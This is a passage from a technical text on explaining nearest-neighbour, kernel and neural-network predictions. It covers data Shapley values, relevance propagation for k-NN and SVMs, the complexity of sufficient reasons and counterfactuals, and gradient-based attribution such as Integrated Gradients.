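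With two classes, this changes the values of A, B and C to 2/3, −1/3 and 1/6. C's value halves because, when C is added first, it now raises the score from the 1/2 of a random guess instead of from 0. The revised recursion is longer but just as fast, and Wang and Jia found that it detected mislabelled examples better than the original on most of their datasets. The model and its prediction are the same under both conventions, so anyone who reads the values as an explanation should know which convention produced them.

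A method can also score either the share of votes or the final decision. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) scores the decision, also in $O(N \log N)$ steps. Once $k$ examples are present, a new example changes the decision only if it displaces the current $k$-th neighbour, has a different label from that neighbour, and the other $k - 1$ neighbours are evenly split. Jia and colleagues' version scores the share of votes, so an example also gets credit for turning a 3–2 majority into a 4–1 majority.

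Bax assumes that the model makes no decision until it has $k$ examples, which can oddly give an example with the wrong label as much credit as one with the right label. Suppose $k = 3$ and there are only three examples, two with the right label and one with the wrong label. If a correct decision is worth 1 and no decision is worth 0, each example is worth 1/3, because the model can't decide without all three. Jia and colleagues' score gives 1/3 to each example with the right label and 0 to the one with the wrong label.

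### Values when distances are nearly equal

All these values depend on the ranking of the examples, which is unstable when there are many features, so the values are unstable too. With $k = 1$ and only one training example of the right class, the recursion gives that example a value of 1 if it is the nearest and 1/700 if it is the 700th. When distances are nearly equal, a small measurement error can move the example a long way down the ranking.

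Near-equal distances also make the calculation harder to speed up. Jia and colleagues show that values accurate to within $\varepsilon$ need only the $1/\varepsilon$ nearest examples, or the $k$ nearest if $k$ is larger, so an accuracy of 0.01 with a small $k$ needs the nearest 100. They find these examples by hashing, which sorts the data into buckets so that close examples usually share one. In Wang and Jia's corrected analysis of this search, the speed-up disappears as the last example needed and the next one become equally distant, because the buckets can no longer separate them.

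### When closer neighbours count for more

Many k-NN models give closer neighbours more weight. The prediction is then a weighted average,

$$\hat y(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

taken over the $k$ nearest examples in $S$, and the divisor changes whenever the neighbours change. The swap argument no longer works, because swapping two examples can change the score by a different amount for almost every set. Jia and colleagues could compute exact values only by going through the possible sets of $k$ neighbours, which takes about $N^k$ steps.

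In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) estimated that with $k = 5$ this would take over 1,000 hours for 100 training examples. They made the problem easier by scoring only the predicted class and rounding the weights to a few levels, usually eight. With two classes, they count the right class's weights as positive and the other's as negative, so adding an example matters only if it moves the total across zero. Because rounded weights allow few different totals, the algorithm can count how many sets have each total without checking each set. Its running time grows with $N^2$.

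To test whether the weights helped, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in 13 datasets and checked whether those examples received low values. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranked below a correctly labelled one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MNIST, exact weighted values scored 0.831, while Jia and colleagues' unweighted values scored 0.724. On a fraud dataset, the scores were 0.751 and 0.556. The weighted values beat both unweighted versions on 12 datasets and tied with the better one on the other. This is good evidence that the values find bad data when they are summed over many states, but weaker evidence that they explain a single prediction well.

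*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, preprint, July 2026) removes most of the remaining computation. The Shapley value depends only on the sum of many scores, so sets with the same total weight can share one division. The method therefore uses a table of such groups instead of a list of sets. In the paper's small example, four pairs of neighbours each have a total weight of 3 and give four different predictions. Their squared errors before division are 0, 25, 16 and 1, so together the pairs contribute $42/3^2 = 42/9$.

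The exact methods compare as follows, where $W$ is the number of weight levels and the cost is for one new state.

| Votes and score | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, classification or regression | $N \log N$ | Jia and colleagues |
| Weighted votes, any score | $N^k$ | Jia and colleagues |
| Weighted votes, predicted class only | $W k^2 N^2$ | Wang and colleagues |
| Weighted regression (squared error), class shares or predicted class | $W k^2 N$ after sorting | Lyu and Peng |

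With 100,000 examples and $k = 5$, Lyu and Peng's algorithm took 8.5 seconds per state. Rounding the weights to eight levels usually changed the examples' ranking only a little. They also have a version that doesn't round them and keeps the error below a chosen limit. They prove that no fast exact method exists for regression scored by absolute error instead of squared error, unless a large class of counting problems, widely believed to be hard, is easy.

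Exact values matter most when people will look at the top of the ranking. Lyu and Peng gave random sampling the same computing time as their exact method and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With 10 test states, agreement fell from 0.93 for 150 training examples to 0.34 for 100,000. On their largest datasets, two sampling runs of 3,000 orders each disagreed on 62% of the examples in the top tenth, so a user could see largely different "most valuable examples" from the same model and data.

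Lyu and Peng altered the target values of some examples, and sampling found those examples as well as the exact values did, so people who only want to clean a dataset may not need exact values. Lyu and Peng say they used generative AI to help develop and write the proofs. They compared their algorithms with exhaustive enumeration on 12,000 small cases, and the results agreed.

### A large distance can be irrelevant

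For features, the obvious approach is to split the distance to the nearest neighbour into one part per feature. A small example shows why this fails. Let the model store one positive example, $u_+ = (2, 0)$, and one negative example, $u_- = (0, 0)$, and let the new state be $x = (1.5, 3)$. The squared distances are

$$\|x - u_+\|^2 = 0.25 + 9 = 9.25, \qquad \|x - u_-\|^2 = 2.25 + 9 = 11.25,$$

so with $k = 1$ the model predicts the positive class. Feature 2 supplies 9 of the 9.25, or 97% of the squared distance to the winner. But it adds the same 9 to the loser's distance, so it contributes nothing to the decision. The decision depends on the difference, $11.25 - 9.25 = 2$, and all of that comes from feature 1. If feature 2 were 3,000 instead of 3, the prediction would be the same.

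The same subtraction explains the predictions for the earlier loan applicant, whose nearest neighbour changed with the unit of account age. With account age in years, the model predicts repayment. Late payments contribute 25 to that prediction, the debt ratio contributes 0.36 and account age contributes −0.99. With account age in months, the model predicts default. Account age contributes 143 to that prediction and late payments contribute −25. A loan officer who saw the second set of scores could tell that account age had determined the prediction, and might then question the unit.

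When $k = 1$, the two examples to compare are the nearest one from each class. When $k$ is larger, several examples vote, so it is less clear which differences to take.

### Rewriting k-NN as a network

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rewriting k-NN as a small neural network that makes the same decisions. The network needs no training, because its weights come directly from the stored examples. The method applies to two-class problems with Euclidean distance and an odd $k$.

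The first layer has one unit for every pair of a positive example $u_i$ and a negative example $u_j$. The unit computes the difference between the two squared distances,

$$z_{ij} = \|x - u_j\|^2 - \|x - u_i\|^2 = w_{ij} \cdot (x - m_{ij}),$$

where $w_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j)$ and $m_{ij}$ is the midpoint between the two examples. The squares of $x$ cancel, so the unit is linear. It is positive when $x$ is closer to the positive example. In the two-point case, $w = (4, 0)$ and $m = (1, 0)$, which gives $z = 4 \times 0.5 = 2$ as before.

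Two further layers pick out the pair that matters. Let $q = (k+1)/2$, the number of votes needed for a majority. For each negative example $j$, the second layer takes the $q$-th largest of the values $z_{ij}$ and calls it $h_j$. The third layer takes the $q$-th smallest of the values $h_j$ as the output $g(x)$. For a fixed $j$, the largest $z_{ij}$ belongs to the nearest positive example, so the $q$-th largest belongs to the $q$-th nearest positive example. The third layer selects the $q$-th nearest negative example in the same way. The output is therefore

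$$g(x) = D_-^2 - D_+^2,$$

where $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the distances to the $q$-th nearest positive and negative examples.

Apart from ties, $g(x)$ has the same sign as the vote. If the positive class wins, at least $q$ of the $k$ nearest examples are positive, so at most $q - 1$ are negative. The $q$-th positive example is then among the $k$ nearest and the $q$-th negative example is not, so $D_+ < D_-$ and $g(x)$ is positive. If the negative class wins, the same argument gives a negative $g(x)$. Barceló and colleagues describe k-NN in the same way, as a growing ball where the first class with $q$ examples inside it wins.

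The rewriting replaces a vote count, which changes in jumps, with a margin that changes continuously as $x$ moves. The margin is in units of squared distance, so it doesn't show how many votes the winner had. With $k = 5$, a unanimous vote and a 3–2 vote can have the same margin if each class's third-nearest example is at the same distance in both cases.

### Passing the margin back to the features

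Bley and colleagues then use layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes a network's output back through its layers to the input. They spread the margin over a band of neighbours on either side of the $q$-th, instead of assigning all of it to the one pair that produced it. Each positive example in the band gets an equal share $p_i$, and each negative example gets an equal share $p_j$. They recommend the widest possible band, which is the $k$ nearest examples of each class.

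To divide a pair's share among the features, the method compares $x$ with a reference point. A parameter $\eta$ between 0 and 1 places this point on the line from the origin to the pair's midpoint. The feature scores are

$$E_\eta(x) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j \,(x - \eta\, m_{ij}) \odot w_{ij},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists feature by feature. The calculation treats the shares as fixed, although moving $x$ far enough would change the neighbours.

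The scores are easiest to read when $\eta = 1$, because they then reduce to

$$E_1(x) = \sum_j p_j (x - u_j)^2 - \sum_i p_i (x - u_i)^2,$$

with the squares taken feature by feature. A feature's score is its average squared gap to the negative neighbours minus its average squared gap to the positive ones. A loan officer with ten borrowers and three features could check this by hand.

The method is fast because this formula has separate sums over the positive and negative examples, which avoids computing every pair. The scores for $\eta = 0$ also split into two sums, and the scores for any other $\eta$ are a mixture of the two cases. Bley and colleagues say the whole method takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the original model.

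In the two-point case, the scores are $(1.5 - \eta,\ 3) \odot (4, 0) = (6 - 4\eta,\ 0)$. Feature 2 correctly gets zero for every $\eta$. Feature 1 gets 2 when $\eta = 1$, which matches the margin. It gets 2.8 when $\eta = 0.8$, the value Bley and colleagues recommend for k-NN, because the reference point $(0.8, 0)$ is then on the negative side of the boundary, with a margin of −0.8.

When $\eta$ is below 1, the scores also depend on where the origin is. Adding 10 to feature 1 in every example and in the new state leaves the distances unchanged, but with $\eta = 0.8$ it raises feature 1's score from 2.8 to 10.8. Bley and colleagues standardise each feature to a mean of zero, which makes the origin the average state. Using the method on raw data would give different scores for the same model.

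The scores can't correct a distance that includes irrelevant features. In the earlier example with 100 irrelevant features, one or two of them will typically contribute more than the relevant feature that favours borrower A. A ranking that puts them at the top accurately reflects the model, and the loan officer could learn from it that the model is comparing borrowers on irrelevant features.

### Kernel classifiers

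The same approach works for support vector machines (SVMs) with a Gaussian kernel, which also compare a new state with stored examples. Such a model computes

$$f(x) = \sum_l y_l\, \alpha_l \exp(-\gamma \|x - u_l\|^2) + \theta$$

and predicts the class from the sign. The stored examples $u_l$ have labels $y_l$ of 1 or −1 and learned weights $\alpha_l$, while $\theta$ is a learned offset. The larger $\gamma$ is, the faster an example's effect fades with distance.

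Unlike a k-NN vote, $f$ has a gradient, but the gradient can be misleading. For the two points from before, with equal weights of 1, no offset and $\gamma = 1$, the slope of $f$ at $x$ is nearly four times as steep along feature 2 as along feature 1. But moving along feature 2 makes $x$ more or less similar to both examples at once, which changes the size of $f$ but can never change its sign.

Bley and colleagues remove this effect by comparing the logarithms of the two classes' total similarities. This gives a network like the one for k-NN, but it uses smooth versions of the maximum and minimum instead of the ranked ones, and each pair's unit has an offset that depends on its weights. The network's output always has the same sign as $f$. For the two points, the output is again 2 and feature 2 again scores zero.

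Bley and colleagues used this version to study how an SVM predicted the quality of white wines from 11 chemical measurements. With a small $\gamma$, the scores for each measurement followed nearly straight lines, but with a larger $\gamma$, they depended on combinations of measurements. In wines with little chloride, a moderate amount of sugar raised the predicted quality most, while in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar steadily lowered it. They suggest that sugar may strengthen a salty taste, but the scores describe only the model, so testing this explanation would require a tasting experiment.

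### How the scores did in deletion tests

Bley and colleagues ran deletion tests of their method on 11 datasets. They call the method LRP-KNN for nearest neighbours and LRP-SVM for kernel classifiers. They replaced the removed features with values that fitted the remaining ones. After each removal, they recorded 1 if the model still predicted the original class and −1 if it didn't. The score is the average of these numbers, and lower is better.

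For k-NN, LRP-KNN was compared with two methods that work on any model. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. SHAP estimates Shapley values for features by removing them one after another in random orders. LRP-KNN had the best result on 9 of the 11 datasets. The table shows six of the 11.

| Dataset | Features | LRP-KNN | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
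| PneumoniaMNIST | 784 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| BreastMNIST | 784 | 0.267 | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| Catalyst | 49 | 0.369 | 0.487 | 0.559 |
| Diabetes Risk | 16 | 0.278 | 0.413 | 0.517 |
| Raisin | 7 | 0.623 | 0.632 | 0.705 |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.222 |

The largest gaps were on the two medical image datasets. On PneumoniaMNIST, LRP-KNN's score of 0.189 means that the original prediction stayed the same for about 59% of the removal steps, compared with about 93% for SHAP and 94% for occlusion. SHAP did better on Car Evaluation and on Rice, where it scored 0.661 and LRP-KNN scored 0.683. On Raisin and a property-price dataset, LRP-KNN's lead over SHAP was smaller than the standard deviation that Bley and colleagues report, so those two results are weak evidence that LRP-KNN is better.

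Occlusion does badly on k-NN because removing one feature rarely changes the vote. If 784 pixels contribute equally to the margin, and removing a pixel takes away only its own contribution, then removing any one leaves 783/784 of the margin and the same prediction. Occlusion then gives every pixel a score of zero, so its ranking is arbitrary. LRP-KNN works with the margin itself, so it can detect contributions too small to change the vote alone.

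SHAP can flip the vote because it removes many features together, and it credits the feature whose removal flips it. But Bley and colleagues ran it with only 10 random removal sequences. If the vote flips once in each sequence, at most 10 of the 784 pixels receive any score. SHAP's poor results on images may therefore reflect the small number of sequences more than a weakness of Shapley values. More sequences would have taken more time, and even 10 require about 7,840 evaluations of the model for each image, compared with about two for LRP-KNN. Car Evaluation has only 6 features, so 10 sequences cover them much better, and SHAP performed best on that dataset.

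Bley and colleagues also chose LRP-KNN's settings by experiment. They generated 130 artificial datasets with 20 features each, tried different settings on some of them, and chose rules that did well on the same kind of deletion test. The final comparison used other data, which limits the advantage LRP-KNN gained from this tuning, but they report no similar search for the competing methods. Deletion tests also have weaknesses, since the result depends partly on how the tester fills in the removed features.

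The results for SVMs were more mixed. Compared with five other methods, LRP-SVM came first on 6 of the 11 datasets and second on 2. On PneumoniaMNIST it scored 0.354, and the next best method, occlusion, scored 0.494. Bley and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. On every dataset, multiplying each feature by its gradient gave better results on the rewritten network than on the original formula. Their way of passing relevance backwards improved the results further. The first comparison supports the rewriting itself, because both versions used the same attribution method, which had no parameters to tune.

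## Smallest sufficient feature sets and smallest changes for nearest neighbours

Feature scores rank the features behind a k-NN prediction but give no guarantees about it. A loan officer who learns that late payments and the debt ratio have the highest scores still doesn't know whether those two values are enough to determine the prediction, or how much they would have to change to reverse it. A sufficient reason gives an exact answer to the first question, and a counterfactual gives one to the second. The time needed to compute them depends heavily on the distance function.

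### Minimal and minimum reasons

Let $f(x)$ be the class the model predicts for input $x$. A sufficient reason for this prediction is a set $X$ of features such that $f(z) = f(x)$ for every input $z$ that matches $x$ on $X$. The set of all features always qualifies, so people look for small ones. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is *minimum* if no sufficient reason has fewer features.

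Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three yes-or-no features, where {1, 2} and {3} are both minimal but only {3} is minimum. A lender's model could behave this way. Suppose the features record whether an applicant has a steady job (1), savings (2) and a guarantor (3). The model uses $k = 1$ and Hamming distance, and stores one past borrower for every combination of answers except yes to all three. The borrowers with a guarantor repaid, and so did the one with both a job and savings. The other three defaulted.

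A new applicant answers yes to all three questions. The nearest borrowers each differ from her in one answer and all repaid, so the model predicts repayment. Having a guarantor is enough to guarantee that prediction, whatever her other answers are. Having both a job and savings is also enough, but neither is enough alone.

A closest counterfactual is a state $z$ that minimises $\mathrm{dist}(x, z)$ subject to $f(z) \ne f(x)$. For the prediction to change, this applicant would have to lose two things, her guarantor and either her job or her savings. Any counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because the prediction stays the same if all the features in a sufficient reason keep their values.

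### Class regions under Euclidean distance

As in Bley and colleagues' network, a linear inequality determines which of two examples is closer to a state in Euclidean distance. The points equally far from both examples form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line that divides a plane. With $k = 1$, the states closer to a given positive example than to any negative example satisfy one such inequality per negative example, so they form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The model predicts the positive class on the union of these polyhedra, one for each positive example.

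For larger $k$, the winning class again needs $q = (k+1)/2$ votes. Suppose we choose $q$ positive examples, and $q - 1$ negative examples that may be closer. The positive class wins if every chosen positive example is at least as close as every negative example we did not choose. Each choice gives another polyhedron. With 100 examples in each class, the number of polyhedra grows from 100 for $k = 1$ to 495,000 for $k = 3$ and about 800 million for $k = 5$.

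A set of features is sufficient if no input that matches $x$ on those features lies in a polyhedron of the other class. Checking each polyhedron is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. To find the closest counterfactual, we minimise $\|z - x\|^2$ over each polyhedron of the other class and keep the point with the smallest value. Each minimisation is a convex quadratic program, which also has fast algorithms.

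In the earlier two-point model, where only feature 1 affected the decision, the negative region contains the states with feature 1 below 1. The state $(1.5, 3)$ stays positive as long as feature 1 is fixed at 1.5, so {1} is a sufficient reason and {2} isn't. The smallest change moves feature 1 from 1.5 to the boundary at 1, and the prediction changes just past that point because ties go to the positive class.

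The smallest Euclidean change often alters many features. Suppose a model stores one example of each class, and the two differ by 1 on each of 100 features. For an input identical to the positive example, the nearest boundary point is halfway to the negative one. Reaching it means changing all 100 features by 0.5, a change of length 5. Changing only 50 features, each by 1, also reaches the boundary, but the length is about 7.1. A person would probably prefer the explanation with fewer features, but minimising Euclidean distance selects the change to all 100.

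### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

A greedy procedure finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the features, goes through them in any order, and removes each one only if the remaining features are still sufficient. This takes one check per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. The result is minimal because a feature that was necessary when the set was larger is still necessary after others are removed.

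The set that remains depends on the order in which the procedure tries to remove features. For the applicant with three yeses, starting with the guarantor leaves {job, savings}, while starting with the job leaves {guarantor}. The procedure doesn't show whether another order would have given a smaller set.

Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a minimum reason is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof translates a well-known hard problem, vertex cover, into k-NN. The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

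For $k = 1$ and Hamming distance, the translation works as follows.

1. Make one yes-or-no feature for each point in the network, and let the state $x$ be all zeros.
2. For each link, store a negative example with ones at the link's two ends.
3. For each of those ends, store a positive example with a single one there.

The positive examples are at distance 1 from $x$ and the negative ones at distance 2, so the model predicts the positive class. If a set of features contains neither end of some link, those two features can both change to one, which makes the state equal to a negative example and flips the prediction. If the set contains an end of every link, each negative example has a one where the state must keep a zero. The positive example that has a zero there, and otherwise matches the negative one, is always closer to the state than the negative one is. The sufficient reasons are therefore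 exactly the vertex covers.

This construction also shows how badly the greedy procedure can do. In a network with one central point linked to 99 others, the central feature alone is a minimum reason. If the procedure removes that feature first, it has to keep all the other 99. Both reasons are minimal, and the model has only 199 stored examples.

### Other distances and larger k

The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results for two classes and a fixed odd $k$. The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of absolute differences. "P" means the time needed grows as a fixed power of the size of the data.

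| Distance | $k$ | Check a sufficient reason | Find a minimum reason | Find the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any | P | NP-complete | P |
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| $\ell_1$ | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Hamming | 1 | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Hamming | 3 or more | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete |

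NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known fast algorithms. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is thought to be harder still, because even a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly would probably not solve it quickly. Finding a minimal reason is fast in the settings where checking one is fast, and hard in the others.

Changing from Euclidean to $\ell_1$ distance makes counterfactuals hard to find, even for a model with $k = 1$ and just two stored examples. To change the prediction, the input must close the gap between its distances to the two examples. Moving a feature can reduce this gap only while its value lies between the two examples' values, because outside that range both distances change equally. Features therefore differ in how far they must move and how much of the gap they can close. Choosing a set of features that closes the gap with the least total movement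 is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

Checking sufficiency stays easy for $k = 1$ under $\ell_1$ or Hamming distance because it requires testing only one state for each stored example of the other class. That state takes the example's values in the features outside the set. Copying these values brings the state as close as possible to the example and reduces its distance to any other example by at most the same amount. So if none of the tested states changes the prediction, no state does. With $k = 3$, the state may have to approach two examples of the other class at once, and a value that brings it closer to one can take it further from the other.

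The entries for Euclidean distance omit the effect of $k$ on running time, which grows roughly as the number of examples raised to a multiple of $k$ because the method goes through the possible sets of neighbours. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm without $k$ in the exponent is unlikely to exist. A model with $k = 1$ is therefore much easier to explain in this way than one with $k = 15$, although the model with the larger $k$ may predict better.

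### What solvers can handle

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and general-purpose solvers often do well on ordinary ones. For yes-or-no features and $k = 1$, Barceló and colleagues tried an integer programming solver, which minimises a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers, and a SAT solver, which looks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

The SAT version uses Hamming distance, so a state is closer to example $o$ than to example $s$ if it agrees with $o$ on more than half of the features where $o$ and $s$ differ. The solver looks for a state and an example of the other class such that the state is closer to that example than to any example of the original class. A further condition limits the number of changed features, and a binary search finds the smallest limit that works. The method needs one condition for every pair of examples from opposite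 classes, or 250,000 conditions when each class has 500 examples.

Karimi and colleagues had used the same kind of search on other models in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019). When the solver reports that no counterfactual exists within some distance, it has proved this, so the user knows that the search didn't miss a smaller change.

On random data with coin-flip labels, Barceló and colleagues found that integer programming scaled considerably better than SAT solving, although the integer programming solver had the advantage of running on eight processor threads while the SAT solver ran on one. They also computed Euclidean counterfactuals and minimal $\ell_1$ reasons for MNIST images at several resolutions. They conclude that a 2020 laptop can compute explanations for hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored examples, compared with the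 60,000 examples in the full MNIST training set.

In the earlier example, changing 13 pixels changed an image's classification from 4 to 9. Flipping one pixel can change the difference between two Hamming distances by at most 2. Some stored 9 must therefore have been at most 26 pixels further from the original image than the nearest stored 4 was, a fact the list of neighbours doesn't show.

Earlier work had used solvers for k-NN. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023), give what they believe is the first optimisation model for the task. A yes-or-no variable for each stored example records whether it is a neighbour of the changed state, and one more variable gives the radius that separates neighbours from the rest. The solver changes the state as little as possible while keeping exactly $k$ examples inside the radius, most of them from the desired class.

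This becomes slow when there are many examples. In *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023) speed it up for $\ell_1$ distance. First they discard examples too far away to vote. If they know a counterfactual at distance $r$, they need only consider states within $r$ of $x$. Their better filter amounts to dropping every example whose distance from $x$ exceeds that of the $k$-th nearest by more than $2r$. Next they solve a smaller problem that leaves out most examples of the undesired class and treats groups of examples from the desired class as single units. If the answer fails on the full data, they restore the omitted examples near it and solve again.

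Contardo and colleagues tested these ideas on subsets of nine datasets, capped at 500 to 4,000 examples, with $k$ from 5 to 35 and a limit of one hour per run. The average time fell from 780 seconds to 451 seconds. They counted each unfinished run as one hour, so both true averages are higher.

The filter probably helps least when there are many features. Contardo and colleagues take a stored example as the first known counterfactual, so $r$ is at least the distance to the nearest example. The filter therefore drops only examples at least three times as far away as the nearest one. With 300 independent Gaussian features, no example is nearly that far away, so the filter would remove nothing.

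*Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) describes an optimisation method for Euclidean distance that Barceló and colleagues consider very similar to theirs, though without a theoretical analysis. *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data* (Carrizosa, De Leone and Magagnini, 2025) reports that the first method's solving time doubles as $k$ increases, which fits the growth in possible sets of neighbours. It also offers a faster search without a guarantee. The search starts from a real record with the desired prediction, shifts it at random to find new sets of neighbours, and solves a small problem for each promising set.

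### Guarantees about impossible states

A solver can prove that an explanation is the smallest possible, but the smallest explanation may involve states that never occur. Suppose 101 yes-or-no features all record the same fact and so always agree in real data. The model has $k = 1$ and stores a positive example of all ones and a negative example of all zeros. For a new state of all ones, any single feature is enough to determine the prediction if the features always agree. Yet a sufficient reason needs 51 features, because it must also hold for impossible states in which they disagree. There are about $2 \times 10^{29}$ such sets of 51, and the solver chooses among them arbitrarily. The closest counterfactual is also an impossible state, because it changes 51 of the features and leaves the other 50 alone.

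Numerical features raise a further problem under Euclidean distance. With $k = 1$, if one feature grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the nearest example is eventually the one with the largest value of that feature. A sufficient reason can therefore omit a feature only if the examples with its largest and smallest values both belong to the predicted class, ties aside. For a loan applicant, whether the reason must include income could depend on the class of the borrower with the highest income. Omitting several features together is even harder, because they can grow in any combination. With many features, a sufficient reason may have to include nearly all of them.

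Counterfactuals can fail in the opposite way, by being too small to mean anything. Suppose that among 300 standardised features the nearest examples of the two classes lie at distances 21 and 21.5 from the new state and are 24.5 apart. The boundary between them is then only

$$\frac{21.5^2 - 21^2}{2 \times 24.5} \approx 0.43$$

away. Spread over 300 features, that is a typical change of 0.025 standard deviations in each, probably less than the measurement error. If no other example interferes, this change alters the prediction. It correctly shows that the model was close to a different answer, but it gives an applicant nothing to act on. The tiny changes follow from distance concentration, since nearly equal distances put the boundary close to almost every state.

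The 13 pixels changed in the 4 come from the same kind of minimisation. The definition doesn't require them to close the gap at the top, which is how a person would turn a 4 into a 9.

### Keeping the changed state realistic

The simplest remedy is to limit the values that features can take. The datasets that Contardo and colleagues use include such limits. Some features, such as gender at birth, must stay fixed, and others, such as age, can only increase. Keeping each feature within its observed range would also prevent the richest borrower's data from determining whether income matters. These limits are linear inequalities, so the sufficiency check and the counterfactual search remain fast under Euclidean distance. They also remain fast with linear relations between features, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. Requiring the 101 copies to agree would reduce the sufficient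 reason to a single feature.

Another option is to accept only real records as counterfactuals. Carrizosa and colleagues measured how much this increases the distance to the counterfactual, using a dataset of Boston house prices with 506 records and 13 features scaled from 0 to 1. For ten records that the model classified as below the median price, they compared the nearest real record on the other side with the closest counterfactual of any kind. With $k = 3$, the real record was 0.57 away on average, and the closest counterfactual was 0.27 away. In one case, the real record was 17 times as far away as the closest counterfactual. But the closest counterfactual was only 0.017 away, so the real record was arguably more informative.

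A real record is certainly a possible state, but it may differ from the input in many ways unrelated to the prediction. In data with hubs, the same few records could also serve as the alternative for many inputs. The faster search by Carrizosa and colleagues usually ends somewhere between the real record and the closest counterfactual. For nine of the ten records, it closed at least half the gap between the two, in under a minute on average. But once the search moves away from the real record, nothing in the method keeps the new state realistic.

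Parmentier and Vidal address this in *Optimal counterfactual explanations in tree ensembles* (2021) by limiting how unusual the changed state may be. They measure this with an isolation forest, a set of randomly built decision trees that separate unusual states from the rest after only a few splits. They add the forest to the optimisation problem, so the solver looks for the closest change with an acceptable score. Their method explains decision-tree models, but a k-NN program could include the same limit because it applies to the changed state. This would add many yes-or-no variables and rule out the fast Euclidean method. The search by Karimi and colleagues can also include plausibility conditions. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it still found closer counterfactuals than earlier optimisation methods.

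Carrizosa and colleagues also address changes smaller than the measurement error. They replace every record with a box of possible values, which extends 10% of each feature's average in either direction, and look for a whole box with the desired prediction. This is a stricter requirement for a counterfactual, but their classification rule weakens it. They measure the distance between two boxes at their closest points and give the box a single label. Suppose a box covers the values from −1 to 1 on one feature, and the nearest examples are a positive one at 1.2 and a negative one at −1.3, both known exactly. With $k = 1$ the box is labelled positive, but the model would classify a point at −1 as negative. An applicant whose true value was −1 after making the recommended change would still be refused.

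## Attributing a neural network's prediction to its input features

A neural network has a continuous output, usually the score of the predicted class. Feature attribution methods divide that output, or a change in it, among the input features. Their results differ because they compare the input with different alternatives. Some consider only tiny changes to the input, while others compare it with a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.

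### Gradients and saturation

The cheapest attribution is the gradient itself, which gives feature $i$ the score $\partial f/\partial x_i$. *Gradient × input* multiplies this by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient gives $w_i$ for every input, while gradient × input gives $w_i x_i$, the amount the feature adds to this prediction. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a photograph of a scooter to show why the difference matters. Scores based on the gradient alone were high in parts of the empty street, because motorbike-like shapes there would have raised the network's score for "scooter", even though the street itself was not evidence for a scooter.

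Both methods need only one backward pass, but both fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x).$$

Suppose a network has a single input feature, $x$, and its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based score for the feature is also 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This failure is called *saturation*. A classifier that is almost certain a photograph shows a dog may have near-zero gradients for the pixels that led to that prediction.

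### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion makes a large change instead of a tiny one. It sets feature $i$ to its baseline value, which gives the state $x_{\setminus i}$, and records

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the score is $1 - 0 = 1$. The method needs $d + 1$ evaluations of the model, or 30,001 for a 100 × 100 colour image. Covering patches instead of single values reduces this number.

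Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores, a property called *implementation invariance*. Occlusion also gives a score of zero to any feature that the function ignores. But it can also give zero to features that matter if they duplicate each other, like the wheels and windows in the earlier car example.

### Integrated Gradients

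Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the state:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the saturated function, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

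The scores always add up to the change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. This is because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the step, and these small changes add up to the whole change.

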